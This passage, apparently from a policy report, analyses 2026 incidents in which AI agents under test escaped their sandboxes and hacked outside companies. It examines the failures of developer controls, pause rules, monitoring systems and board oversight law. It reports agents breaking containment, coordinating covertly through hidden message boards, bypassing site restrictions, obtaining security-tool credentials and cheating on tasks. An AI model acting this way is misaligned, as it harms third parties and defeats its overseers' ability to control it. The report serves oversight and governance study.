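In this case AISI made the decisions that a developer's research and security teams normally make. It allowed internet access, wrote the prompts, and chose how to monitor the runs. AISI acknowledged that its design had partly enabled the behaviour. It had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models and had not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also led the agent to treat the challenge as having no legitimate solution. By October, AISI (2026) was arguing that a test environment must prevent harm no matter how the model behaves.

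Anthropic had trained the model. Its board has no authority over a government body's network, but it can set conditions for handing the model over. Anthropic admitted in August that its security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". It has since asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to block internet access by default, check the sandbox before each evaluation, and confirm that the task can be solved. It also asked them to state the task's limits as instructions and to use live monitoring that ends any run that exceeds those limits.

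Such conditions are easy to justify for a contractor such as Irregular, but harder to justify for a government tester, whose results are useful because the developer does not control them. A developer that is allowed to specify how AISI contains a model could also use those rules to make the test less thorough.

AISI gets its access to models through voluntary agreements, as Calcalistech notes. This weakens the government's position, because Anthropic can decide whether to submit a model. In September it released Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to AISI, the first time it had bypassed the institute, according to Jones (2026) in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*. The timing does not prove a connection with the July incident, and AISI's researchers did include Mythos 5.1 in their October study.

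The agreement between developer and tester is therefore the main place to settle who can stop a run, who tells the victims and who may read the records. For their investigations, AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers on each side could read the full transcripts and a larger group could read redacted ones. Other developers and testers could settle such terms before a test begins, and could also agree to warn each other about incidents. Anthropic had identified its first three incidents by 24 July, the day before AISI's agents first went beyond their task, and one of the three involved the same model as AISI's agents.

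### Google and Meta

In May 2026, Google's Gemini models reached the open internet during a capture-the-flag test run by Irregular and broke into three companies' servers. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) says that Google confirmed the breaches in September, after the *Wall Street Journal* had reported them, and that Gemini reportedly took no information. *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributes the breaches to a misconfiguration by the testing partner.

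Sabin (2026) observed in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few AI labs not to have disclosed a security lapse. That record reflected what the public knew more than how well Google contained its models.

Irregular therefore supplied the test environment in all four of Anthropic's incidents as well as in Google's. The dates, from January onwards, are consistent with a single fault that nobody found for months, but Irregular could also have made separate mistakes for different clients. Either way, two competing developers relied on the same supplier, and each needed its own way to check that the supplier's sandbox was closed.

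Meta confirmed an incident in August, which CNN reported under the headline *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*. The OECD's *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* names Meta alongside OpenAI and Anthropic. Its summary is AI-generated and mixes several companies' incidents with the Hugging Face attack, so it is poor evidence of what Meta's model did.

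### OpenAI's other incidents

After it became public that OpenAI's agents had entered accounts with exposed credentials, another incident came to light in early September. OpenAI agents had turned DseWiki, an obscure German wiki, into a message board where they shared answers and ways around restrictions. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*, investigators then found similar messages on more than ten other sites, including a high school chemistry wiki, university link shorteners and the personal sites of Polish technology workers.

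The wiki activity was closer to spam than to hacking, though the agents did bypass restrictions to post. OpenAI said it was separate from the July attack and that its wider review had found nothing of comparable severity or scale. The owner of a small site still has to deal with strangers' software writing on it, with no obvious person to complain to.

In another incident, OpenAI agents reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside hosts in 53 instances, according to a September entry linked from the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604*. The main harm was to users' privacy, and the outside hosts may not have been damaged.

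On 25 September, an outside research group called Parse published a reconstruction of the July attack. It found that the agents had created nearly a million shortened links. OpenAI said the findings were consistent with activity it was already investigating.

### Comparing the cases

The table shows the time from the agents' first known action against the affected party to when that party was told. "Unknown" does not mean that a company withheld the information.

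| Developer and case | Who ran the test | Why the boundary failed | Who noticed first | Time until the affected party was told | What the developer or tester published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: Hugging Face, July | OpenAI | Agents broke out of the sandbox | Hugging Face | 9 days | Statement on 21 July, technical report on 26 August |
| Anthropic: three incidents, the earliest in April | Anthropic, in Irregular's environment | Misconfiguration left the internet open | Anthropic, by searching old transcripts | Up to about 3 months for the two companies reached first; longer for the other | Account on 30 July, assessment on 9 September |
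| Anthropic: fourth incident, January | Anthropic, in an environment by the same partner | Misconfiguration left the internet open | Anthropic, in August | About 6 months or more | Included in the 9 September assessment |
| Anthropic and OpenAI: AISI test, July | AISI | AISI allowed internet access and set no limits on its use | AISI's security staff, or the maintainer who refused the code; order unknown | 10 days or less | AISI report on 4 August; AISI and Anthropic analyses on 23 October |
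| Google: three companies, May | Irregular | Misconfiguration | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmation in September, after a press report |
| Meta: one company | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Confirmation in August; further details unknown |
| OpenAI: messages on wikis and other sites | OpenAI | Agents bypassed restrictions; details unknown | Outside investigators, for most of the sites | Unknown | Statements to the press; anything further unknown |

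The table shows that OpenAI is not the only developer to have lost control of its agents. It is weaker evidence of an industry-wide pattern than the number of rows suggests, because the incidents are not independent. Most come from hacking tests run with reduced safeguards, and three rows involve Irregular's environments.

The known cases are more alike in how they were discovered, because in none of them is a monitor watching the agent's own run known to have raised the first alarm. People learned of the incidents from a victim, a search of old records, general network monitoring or outside investigators. Victims also rarely discovered the incidents themselves, since the two companies Anthropic reached in July had noticed nothing.

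Incident counts are a poor way to rank the companies because they depend partly on whether and how thoroughly each company searched. Anthropic's total rose from three to four because it looked again. A developer missing from the table may have had no incident, may not have looked, or may not have disclosed what it found. The announcements cluster between July and September, but this is weak evidence of when agents started doing this, because the earliest known case dates from January.

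Rates can also mislead. Anthropic's first search found six harmful runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500, while Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one in five of its runs at AISI. Anthropic's total covers every run in which a model could have reached the internet, across many tasks and models, whereas AISI's covers one model's attempts at a difficult challenge with the internet deliberately switched on. Neither rate is an estimate of how often an agent will attack an outsider in ordinary use.

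A fairer comparison is how soon each organisation disclosed its incidents after learning of them. OpenAI disclosed its link to Hugging Face after one day, Anthropic published its first three incidents after six days, and AISI published after seven. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* says Google kept its incident quiet for months. That silence lasted at most from May to September, depending on when Google learned of the breaches.

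## Why did internal controls not stop the tests, and what would?

On 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff had an accurate description of what the agents were doing and advised that the run could continue. On 7 July the company restarted its hacking tests, two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI has not published its reasoning for either decision, so outsiders have to infer the causes from what staff knew, what they did, and what the company changed afterwards.

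### What one team knew and another did not

According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the agents' message board, which two groups of employees had already seen. It is not known why the information did not reach the leaders. The team that saw the board in May may never have reported it, or may have told someone who did not understand why it mattered.

The missing information probably mattered most on 7 July. If leaders had known that agents had been exchanging messages since May, in training as well as in testing, they would have had reason to doubt that repairing one piece of software had solved the problem. The missing information explains less about 27 June, because the on-call staff had found the board themselves, though they may not have known its history. A shared log of odd agent behaviour would have shown them that colleagues had seen the same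 thing a month earlier in different work, making it harder to dismiss as a quirk of a hacking test.

Nobody knew some of the relevant facts because nobody had looked for them. OpenAI's timeline starts on 20 April, when agents first wrote a file of their own to the package store, more than a month before the May sighting. Staff went back through old training records only after the attack. They found that cheating on tasks had increased over the training runs that contributed to the incident, and that the more serious forms of unauthorised communication between agents had risen sharply in one of those runs.

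### Neither a security incident nor a safety incident

OpenAI says the controls failed because agents can behave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. A security responder who sees network scanning looks for an intruder, but on 27 June the scanning came from the company's own hacking test. A misalignment researcher would have worried more about agents cooperating when each was supposed to work alone, but such researchers do not normally receive network alerts.

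The repairs of 5 and 6 July fit this explanation. Staff responded as a competent security team would to a server takeover, by closing the flaw that had let the agents in. This did not stop the agents from looking for a way out, and on 8 July they got out through a different flaw.

OpenAI also had two separate plans, which its *Frontier Governance Framework* calls the AI Safety Incident Response Plan and the Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan. An alert from a network monitoring tool would naturally go to people working from the cybersecurity plan, although OpenAI has not said which plan anyone followed in June.

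This diagnosis is comfortable for the company because it attributes the failure to the categories rather than to anyone's judgement, but an episode with another model gives it some support. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), published on 20 July, describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff paused access after seeing the model fail in ways that existing tests had not caught. They restored limited access after building new tests and a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. OpenAI could therefore pause a model when staff recognised its conduct as a safety problem, though it probably also lost less by pausing limited internal use than it would have by interrupting a capability test.

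### Who could stop a test

According to OpenAI's report, the on-call staff "advised" that stopping was unnecessary, which leaves it unclear whether they could have ordered a halt. In August the company promised to clarify who decides to pause an activity, isolate systems, coordinate notice to affected parties and approve a restart, which suggests that the rules had not been clear before.

The likely explanation is that staff had the authority to stop a run, but no rule required them to and the incentives favoured letting it continue. Responders did stop the ExploitGym runs on 19 July, and OpenAI mentions no dispute about whether they were allowed to. But a responder who stops a test unnecessarily has to explain the lost time to the colleagues who were running it, while letting a test continue usually has no consequences.

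Responders also lacked good tools for stopping tests. After the alert of 19 July, it took until the next day to block all new launches of ExploitGym. In late August, OpenAI was still developing software that could find and halt every evaluation of a given type.

### Safeguards for customers but not for research

OpenAI's customers were using models with several protections that the test agents did not have. After the attack, OpenAI ran experiments to see what those protections would have done:

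| Protection in OpenAI's products | What OpenAI found afterwards | Would it spoil a test of hacking ability? |
|---|---|---|
| Filters that detect and block dangerous hacking requests | They would have flagged the agents' ExploitGym work as unsafe | Yes, if they block the work |
| The standard instructions and software around the model, which encourage it to stay within bounds | Attacks on out-of-scope systems can fall more than a hundredfold | Probably not much, if the target stays in bounds |
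| A second model that reviews risky actions before they run | It would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run examined | Not if it blocks only actions outside the target |

The last column is an inference, but it shows why the usual defence of reduced safeguards applies to only some of the missing ones. A filter that refuses hacking requests would make a hacking test pointless, but the test would still be useful if agents were told to leave other people's systems alone and if software read their reasoning and reported to a human. OpenAI had such monitoring before the attack but concentrated it on employees' use of coding agents, not on research.

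The experiments were preliminary, and OpenAI ran them on an incident it already understood. A missing monitor can also be only part of the explanation, because on 27 June a different tool raised an alert, people read it, and the run continued.

### Pressure to release on time

Months before the attack, two employees emailed top executives to say that OpenAI was not monitoring its newest models properly during tests, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026), which carries a *New York Times* story of 29 September. Executives replied that testing had to move as fast as possible so that the models could come out on schedule. The *Times* saw the messages, so the exchange is better documented than most anonymous complaints, but only the employees' word supports the claim that the company added no security measures afterwards.

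*消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of the story, includes OpenAI's response. A spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that OpenAI takes every safety concern seriously, has internal channels for raising them, and acts at once when outside researchers report a vulnerability. He acknowledged that the company had to improve faster, and said it had slowed some of its AI development. But outside researchers told the *Times* that OpenAI had at first disregarded their warnings about flaws, some of which let them read employees' internal messages.

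Employees also told the *Times* that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and its chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, make most day-to-day security decisions, and that chief executive Sam Altman is not closely involved. If so, very senior people were responsible for the trade-off between a release date and better monitoring, though the published accounts do not identify which executives answered the emails.

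The emails are the best available evidence of why a known weakness was still there in July, but they are weaker evidence of why staff made particular decisions. Nobody has reported that the on-call staff on 27 June were thinking about a deadline, and the quick restart on 7 July could reflect commercial pressure or a belief that the repairs had worked. The model behind most of the attack was also a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, although GPT-5.6 Sol was in the same tests.

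Commercial pressure can make lapses in internal controls more likely, but they also happen without it. The UK government's AISI has no product to sell and no launch date to meet, yet in its July test it left internet access open and had no monitor designed to watch the evaluation.

Of the five explanations, the confusion of categories and the lack of a rule requiring a halt best explain what staff did on 27 June. The failure to share information contributes most to explaining the restart. Release pressure and the lack of monitoring help explain why so much depended on a few people reading one alert correctly at a weekend.

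### What the written plan required

OpenAI (2026) published the *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, two days after its agents first got onto the internet through the package store. The framework lists ways OpenAI may learn of an AI safety incident, including automated monitoring, employee reports, and notice from regulators or the press. Several of these channels worked. Employees noticed the message board, and monitoring tools raised alerts.

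Under the framework, staff should next assess whether the event is an AI safety incident, determine its severity, and notify the right teams. Practice seems to have differed from the framework at this point. The published text gives no severity levels for incidents, and its account of incident response does not specify who may halt a test. It summarises a longer internal plan, which may be more specific.

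The framework does assign legal responsibility. According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI Ireland Limited is responsible for complying with European rules and OpenAI OpCo LLC with California's. Several senior people can propose changes to the framework, including the general counsel and the heads of safety systems and information security, and the company reviews it at least once a year. A regulator can use these legal assignments to identify which company to contact, but an on-call responder deciding whether to interrupt a colleague's test needs a different kind of rule.

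On the numbers alone, the threshold would not have covered the attack on Hugging Face, because the known damage to the company was far below 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses.

However, the framework defines systemic risk somewhat more broadly than those numbers. Its definition covers severe harms "including" them, which leaves room for others, and its loss-of-control category covers models that evade their developer's controls. The threshold also refers to risk, so an incident that does limited damage can still matter for what it reveals about a model. A model in the framework's highest tier for hacking can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The agents' use of unknown flaws to break into a working company is evidence that a model may be approaching that tier.

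The framework's scope is also limited. Its risk process applies to covered models that OpenAI has released, but only "in some cases" to models it uses internally, where the risk comes from getting around oversight. A prototype that breaks out of its sandbox could be one of those cases, but the text is unclear. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, similarly questioned whether Europe's rules cover the model that OpenAI blames.

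The incident response plan is the part of the framework that most clearly applies, because its scope is broad and it sets no minimum death toll or financial loss. An attack on one company would therefore fall under OpenAI's procedures for handling incidents, but possibly not under its procedures for assessing risk in advance.

OpenAI's older policy had a related weakness. The OpenAI *Preparedness Framework* requires sufficient safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, but it requires safeguards during development only at the "Critical" level. This makes sense if the main danger is customer misuse, but it gives less protection against a model that causes harm during testing. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting these rules.

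### From an alert to a pause

OpenAI's August reforms start with a list of behaviours that staff must escalate, each with a severity level and a set response. The examples are attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents or separate runs, and getting past a third party's security controls. With this list, staff no longer have to decide whether cooperating agents are a safety or security problem before they report them.

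The company is adding this list to its AI Safety Incident Response Plan, along with the decision rights it promised to clarify and a statement of which teams must take part. OpenAI's report describes these as plans for the new protocol and does not name the people or roles that will hold each right.

Monitoring software reads the agents' available reasoning and their actions. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software flags something worrying, and the most severe alerts page people at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams have not shown within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company was also working on a way to end evaluations automatically when nobody answers the page.

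According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, the pause requirement applies to all evaluations and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI extended it to all tool use by its next model, Astra, after determining on 7 August that Astra might have critical hacking abilities.

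If the alert of 19 July had paged the teams immediately, the rule would have required a pause by 12:33 UTC, about five hours before responders began stopping the runs. A pause by then would also have come before agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at 14:43 and took full control of a machine at 15:59. But the teams would have had to work out within half an hour which activity to pause, which was not obvious from an alert about unusual account activity.

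### Replaying the 27 June alert

On 27 June, staff had already investigated the alert when they let the run continue, so speed was not the main problem. The new rule would have changed what they had to prove.

| | On 27 June | Under the August rule |
|---|---|---|
| What staff find | Agents scanning the network and leaving each other messages | The same |
| What they must decide | Whether there is enough reason to stop the run | Whether they can show that the alert is false |
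| What happens if they are unsure | The run continues | They pause the run |
| Who has to make a case | Anyone who wants to stop | Anyone who wants to continue |

The staff could not have shown that the alert was false, because their own investigation had confirmed that the agents were scanning the network and using the package store to communicate and move around. The rule would therefore have led to a pause, even with the same people and the same facts.

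That outcome depends on what "false" means. A responder could reason that a hacking test is bound to produce hacking, and close the alert as a false positive because it has an innocent explanation. If OpenAI accepts that reading, the rule would have changed nothing on 27 June. For the rule to have any effect, "false" has to mean that the behaviour did not happen or stayed within the limits of the test. The list of behaviours that require escalation helps because it includes unauthorised coordination between agents, whatever the agents were trying to achieve.

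A pause would also have had to cover the right activity and start an investigation. Agents had obtained administrator access to the package store on the evening of 26 June, before the alert. They were first confirmed to have used an added program to run commands there on 29 June, so a prompt halt could have prevented that step. The halt would have come two weeks before they entered Hugging Face's production systems.

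A pause on 27 June might not have prevented the attack. It could have ended the same way as the one in early July, with a repair, a restart and agents escaping through a different flaw. The burden of proof therefore has to apply to the restart as well. Whoever approved the resumption on 7 July would then have had to show that agents could no longer escape through the package store, which is much harder than showing that one known flaw had been fixed.

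### Would the rule stop too much research?

One objection to requiring staff to pause whenever they are unsure is that most alerts will be false, because monitors make mistakes and real escapes are rare. Staff could spend much of their time interrupting harmless work.

The main burden of false alarms would be the staff time needed to check them, as an invented example shows. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 agents a day for ten hours each, and its monitor wrongly pages staff about one run in a thousand, or ten times a day. If each false alarm pauses one run for two hours, the developer loses 20 of its 100,000 daily agent hours, or 0.02%. If three people spend half an hour on each alarm, checking them takes 15 staff hours a day. With ten times as many false alarms, the developer would still lose only 0.2% of its agent hours, but checking would take 150 staff hours a day, roughly the time of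 19 full-time staff.

So for short, separate tests, false alarms are likely to strain people's attention more than computing time. That is the more serious problem, because people who see a hundred false alarms a day learn to dismiss them, which would recreate the conditions of 27 June. OpenAI reduces the load by paging people only for the most severe alerts and by having an automated investigator check each flag before it reaches a person. Its August report doesn't give the false-alarm rate, which an outsider would need to judge whether this works.

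Hacking tests will cause especially many false alarms, because their normal activity resembles an attack. A monitor can avoid these only if someone has listed the machines the agent may access, so that it alerts when the agent accesses any other machine.

The objection is stronger for large training runs, where a pause can leave thousands of chips idle instead of delaying one test result. A company may hesitate to do that over an ambiguous message. OpenAI has nevertheless accepted larger interruptions than the rule would usually cause. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had paused frontier training and moved resources towards safety. The monitoring also uses computing power continuously, which Help Net Security puts at about 20% of the amount used to run the models being monitored.

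A less visible risk is that staff with a deadline will learn to dismiss real alerts as false alarms. The research team is one of the three teams paged, and it knows the most about the test and has the most to lose from a pause. A developer could record every alert that staff dismiss and have people outside the research team review a sample. This review would suit the second and third lines of defence, which most published policies barely mention.

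### Control Room and the escape in September

Another model escaped less than a month after the August reforms became public. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that on 20 September an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that translates website names into network addresses. According to the headline, OpenAI's kill switch failed. OpenAI then paused training of its most powerful models.

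The rule on pausing may still be right, but the escape shows that it is of limited use without a reliable way to carry it out. In November OpenAI announced one. Its *Control Room* describes a central system that tracks the company's research workloads and can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report on the announcement, describes how the system works. Monitoring models check the reasoning and actions of the model in training or testing and, depending on the risk, either alert staff or pause the job. To stop a job, the monitoring system sends the job's ID to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request if it does not. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because the software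 briefly stores recent permissions. OpenAI is trying to shorten this delay.

The system is also designed to fail closed. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all the requests it covers until service returns. This matters because in July agents had obtained credentials for one of OpenAI's security tools. An agent that disabled Control Room would cut off its own model. The drawback is that an ordinary fault could halt much of OpenAI's research, since the system covers all its work on frontier models and OpenAI is extending it to other research.

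Stopping a model's output prevents the agent from choosing new actions but does not undo earlier ones. A program the agent started on someone else's server can keep running, and stolen credentials work until their owner replaces them. Responders would still have to find what the agent left behind and warn the people affected.

### Making the case before the run starts

The measures above all respond to something going wrong, whereas a safety case is made beforehand. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. According to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, by Korbak, Wang and Balesni, OpenAI has had a safety cases programme co-led by Jasmine Wang, one of three safety employees the company later dismissed.

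For a test like ExploitGym, the argument might be that agents cannot reach the internet from the sandbox, that a monitor will detect any agent that does and page someone, and that this person can stop every affected run before an outsider suffers serious harm. The team would need evidence for each claim, such as the results of trying to break the sandbox with the most capable model available, or the time a practice shutdown took.

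Writing this down before a training run or a test is useful because later events can contradict it. On 26 May, agents' access to the internet would have disproved the first claim. On 27 June, the discovery that they were moving through the network would have put it in doubt again. Staff could have seen that the reason for allowing the work no longer held, even if they did not foresee an attack on Hugging Face.

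A safety case can also become a formality, particularly if the team that wants the result writes the argument and its own managers approve it. In April, a team could easily have written a persuasive case that agents without internet access could not attack anyone. A safety case helps only if someone with no stake in the run looks for the weak step in the argument, and if the work stops when a claim fails.

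OpenAI's other plans also focus on earlier stages. OpenAI intends to test alignment throughout a model's life, including in models it never releases, and to set thresholds for acting on misalignment during training. Depending on severity, staff would contain the problem immediately, correct it during the run, or correct it before the next run. OpenAI's November account of managing frontier risk similarly describes safeguards as layers running from training to release.

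### How Anthropic's and Google's cases differ

Anthropic's new conditions for outside testers put more emphasis on checks before a test begins. One check, confirming that the task can be solved, addresses a cause of both companies' incidents. Agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to succeed.

Anthropic's condition that live monitoring must end any run that exceeds its limits is stricter than OpenAI's rule, which gives people 30 minutes to investigate. Anthropic's approach suits tests with clear boundaries, where a breach is easy to detect. OpenAI's leaves more room for judgement in ambiguous cases but lets the agent continue during the investigation. Control Room narrows this difference because it can pause a job without waiting for a person.

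It is less clear what Google changed. Its models reached outside companies from an environment that Irregular ran, so a rule about who at Google may stop a test would have helped only if someone at Google could see what the models were doing. A developer that hands its tests to a contractor needs the contractor's alerts to reach its own staff and an agreement that those staff can stop a test.

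## What does the law require a board of directors to oversee?

Under what Delaware courts call the duty of oversight, directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings the company's most important risks to the board, and they must not knowingly ignore what they learn from it. This duty is separate from the work of managers, who write and carry out rules like OpenAI's 30-minute pause. A board can oversee a company badly, and the company can harm outsiders, without any director breaching this duty.

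Directors' duties depend on the state where a company is incorporated, wherever it has its offices. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, are all Delaware corporations, so their directors' duties depend on Delaware law. The D&O Diary (2026) reports that roughly two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies are also incorporated there.

### How the duty developed

A board's duty of oversight comes from court decisions. *Caremark* (1996) involved a health care company that had paid about $250 million after an investigation into illegal payments to doctors for referring patients. Shareholders argued that the directors should have caught the problem. The judge approved a modest settlement and thought the directors would probably have won, but he wrote that a board must try to make sure a reasonable reporting system exists. He also set a high bar for liability, requiring "a sustained or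 systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight" (quoted in Akin's *Does AI Care About Caremark?*, 2026).

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this standard in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). Directors breach it if they make no good-faith attempt to set up any reporting system or controls. They also breach it, and are liable, if they have a system but consciously fail to monitor it, for example by ignoring a red flag, meaning a warning that reaches them and clearly calls for action. The bank in *Stone* had paid $50 million in penalties for failing to report suspicious transactions, but its directors won because it had a reporting system and nothing suggested they knew the system was failing.

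In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the same court let a claim go ahead against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. In the year before the outbreak, managers received ten reports of listeria, a dangerous bacterium, but the board's minutes never mentioned them, according to VanHofwegen's case summary, *Marchand v. Barnhill*. The board had no food safety committee (Willkie Farr & Gallagher, 2019). The directors pointed out that the company had complied with food regulations, but the court rejected that defence because nominal compliance did not show that the board itself was monitoring safety (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019).

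Two years later, after two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, a Delaware judge let a similar claim proceed against Boeing's directors. Morrison Foerster's *Director Oversight of AI Requires Strong Processes and Good-Faith Engagement* says the plaintiffs mainly alleged that there was no formal system for monitoring safety and that the board received no regular reports about it.

In *McDonald's* (2023), the court extended the duty of oversight to officers, the senior executives who run a company day to day. It refused to dismiss a claim against the company's former head of human resources, according to a summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog. An officer's duty normally covers only their own area and includes passing serious warnings upwards.

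### Why carelessness is not enough

Directors owe the company a duty of care, which requires them to be attentive and informed, and a duty of loyalty, which requires them to act in good faith for its benefit. Since 1986, Delaware has let companies include a charter clause that frees directors from paying damages for breaches of the duty of care (Pollman 2019, *Corporate Oversight and Disobedience*). These clauses are now very common, so a shareholder who could prove that the board was grossly careless would usually recover nothing. The clauses cannot cover bad faith.

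For an oversight claim, bad faith means that directors knew they had to act and deliberately did not. They "must know that they were not discharging their fiduciary obligations", in the words of the court (quoted in Wachtell Lipton, 2026). Judges justify this demanding test partly on the grounds that almost any earlier decision looks careless after a disaster, and that directors who had to pay for every bad outcome would avoid risks that shareholders want the company to take.

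Most oversight claims fail before the shareholder can question any witnesses. The right to sue belongs to the company, and the board normally decides whether to use it. To sue on the company's behalf without asking the board, a shareholder must give specific facts showing that at least half the directors could not judge the matter impartially, usually because they would probably be liable themselves. An $8 billion oversight claim against Meta's directors went to trial in July 2025, but the parties settled soon after the trial began. Yehonatan Shiman, writing on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, thinks it may have been the first such trial of a public company's director.

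A second Boeing case shows how far an honest effort at oversight protects directors, even when the effort fails. In January 2024 a panel blew off a Boeing aircraft in flight, and regulators later identified 97 alleged violations. Shareholders sued again, pointing to years of reports to the board about manufacturing problems. The court dismissed the case in August 2026. Yim, Cohen and Weiden, in *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers*, emphasise that since the earlier crashes the board had created an expert safety committee and discussed safety at every meeting. The court treated the directors' response to the reports as a business decision that it should not second-guess.

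Directors have less protection if they knowingly let illegal conduct continue. Yim and colleagues contrast the Boeing ruling with a 2025 case about Regions Bank, whose board took a year and a half to end practices that broke the law. The court saw signs that the directors had delayed so the bank could plan how to replace the lost revenue, and found this enough to infer bad faith at that early stage of the case.

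### Is containment "mission critical"?

In *Marchand*, the court called food safety compliance "mission critical" for Blue Bell. A board cannot let managers decide whether to tell it about a risk of that kind. JD Supra reports that Blue Bell's managers gave the board general updates on operations and chose whether to include food safety, which the court considered inadequate.

Delaware courts have given no clear test for what counts as mission critical, according to *The Caremark Rule and Board Level AI Risk Management* from the Edmond & Lily Safra Center for Ethics. In most of the cases it lists, the company had to comply with safety or health regulations to stay in business. The center suggests that AI could qualify as mission critical where it is the essence of a company's business.

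Containing agents seems to meet that description at OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies depend on building and testing powerful models, and a serious escape can interrupt that work, as OpenAI found when it paused training. OpenAI's safety policies list loss of control among the most serious risks. Governance Intelligence argued in July that boards should pay attention to who authorises safeguards and how a company governs its test environments.

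The reasoning in the Blue Bell case may not extend to AI developers, for two reasons. Blue Bell's managers worked under detailed food safety rules, whereas few binding rules govern how a developer builds a sandbox. It is also harder to argue that one contractor's hacking test is central to the business of a company as diverse as Alphabet.

Even if a court agreed that containment was mission critical, that alone would not establish liability. *Splitting Caremark's Atom* (Bubb and Cohen, 2026) explains that a judge can more easily infer bad faith when directors make no effort to monitor something so central to the business. A board that made some effort to monitor it can still win the case.

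### Did OpenAI's board have a reporting system?

OpenAI's directors were better placed than Blue Bell's because they already had a Safety and Security Committee that could demand reports from executives. The committee alone makes it hard to argue that the board had no oversight system.

A shareholder would need to show that the committee's work left out the relevant risk. The committee might have received careful reports about released models but none about agents in research environments, or its briefings might have depended on what managers chose to mention. The second possibility resembles *Marchand*. Akin writes that companies that use AI have adopted it so fast that even well-governed ones may lack the minimum reporting the duty requires.

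OpenAI has not published the committee's agendas or said whether any rule required managers to report a containment failure. The briefings it mentioned on 21 July show only that directors were receiving reports after the attack.

### How far the warnings travelled

Yim and colleagues list four conditions that the court in the second Boeing case expected a red flag to meet. Directors must actually have seen it. It must show a need to act so clear that ignoring it implies a conscious disregard of duty. It must also concern misconduct similar enough to what later went wrong, and it must go beyond routine business risk. The table applies these conditions to OpenAI's warnings. The last column gives a judgement of how a court might see each warning if that warning had reached the board.

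| Warning before the attack | Highest level known to have received it | Would it be a red flag if directors had seen it? |
|---|---|---|
| Agents reaching the internet in late May | An internal team | Doubtful, because it showed a leaking sandbox but no attack on an outsider |
| Agents moving through OpenAI's network on 27 June | On-call security staff | Possibly, though the systems at risk were OpenAI's own |
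| Agents in control of the package store on 5 July | Leaders of the incident response | More likely, because agents had taken over a service that connected to the outside |
| Employees' emails about poor monitoring of tests, months earlier | Top executives | Uncertain, because they described a general weakness |

On the public evidence, none of these warnings reached a director before 20 July. If so, a red-flag claim against the directors fails, however clear the warnings look now. The claim would become plausible if records showed that someone told the committee about the package store before tests resumed on 7 July.

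The emails could matter more for officers. In a case about the drug maker Teligent, described by Mondaq, the court let claims go ahead against the chief executive and the chief scientific officer. Shareholders alleged that both were responsible for complying with drug regulations and had not told the board about known problems. The court dismissed the claims against the finance chief, whose job did not cover drug regulation.

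By the same reasoning, a shareholder suing over OpenAI's emails would have to say which executives received them, whether monitoring was part of their job, and what they told the board. The shareholder could argue that the reply about release dates was a conscious choice to leave a known gap open. The executives could respond that it was an ordinary decision about how fast to move and that they had no idea agents would attack another company. Judges usually give weight to that kind of answer.

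Anthropic says nobody noticed the open internet connection until July. If so, its directors had no earlier warning to ignore, and a claim about the earlier incidents would have to be that the board had no system for learning about risks in outside test environments. For Google, much depends on when Alphabet's directors first heard of the May break-ins, and no public account gives that date.

One company's incident is not automatically a red flag for another's board. *Construction Industry Laborers Pension Fund, et al. v. Mike Bingle, et al* (2022), the Delaware Court of Chancery's ruling on the software company SolarWinds, held that general industry warnings were not enough to be a red flag. A sensible director at Meta would have asked about containment after reading about Hugging Face, but failing to ask would probably count only as carelessness.

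### SolarWinds, where the company was the victim

SolarWinds sold software that businesses and government agencies used to manage their computer networks. Russian hackers hid malicious code in its updates, which affected up to 18,000 customers. The company's shares fell almost 40%, and shareholders sued the directors for failing to oversee cybersecurity.

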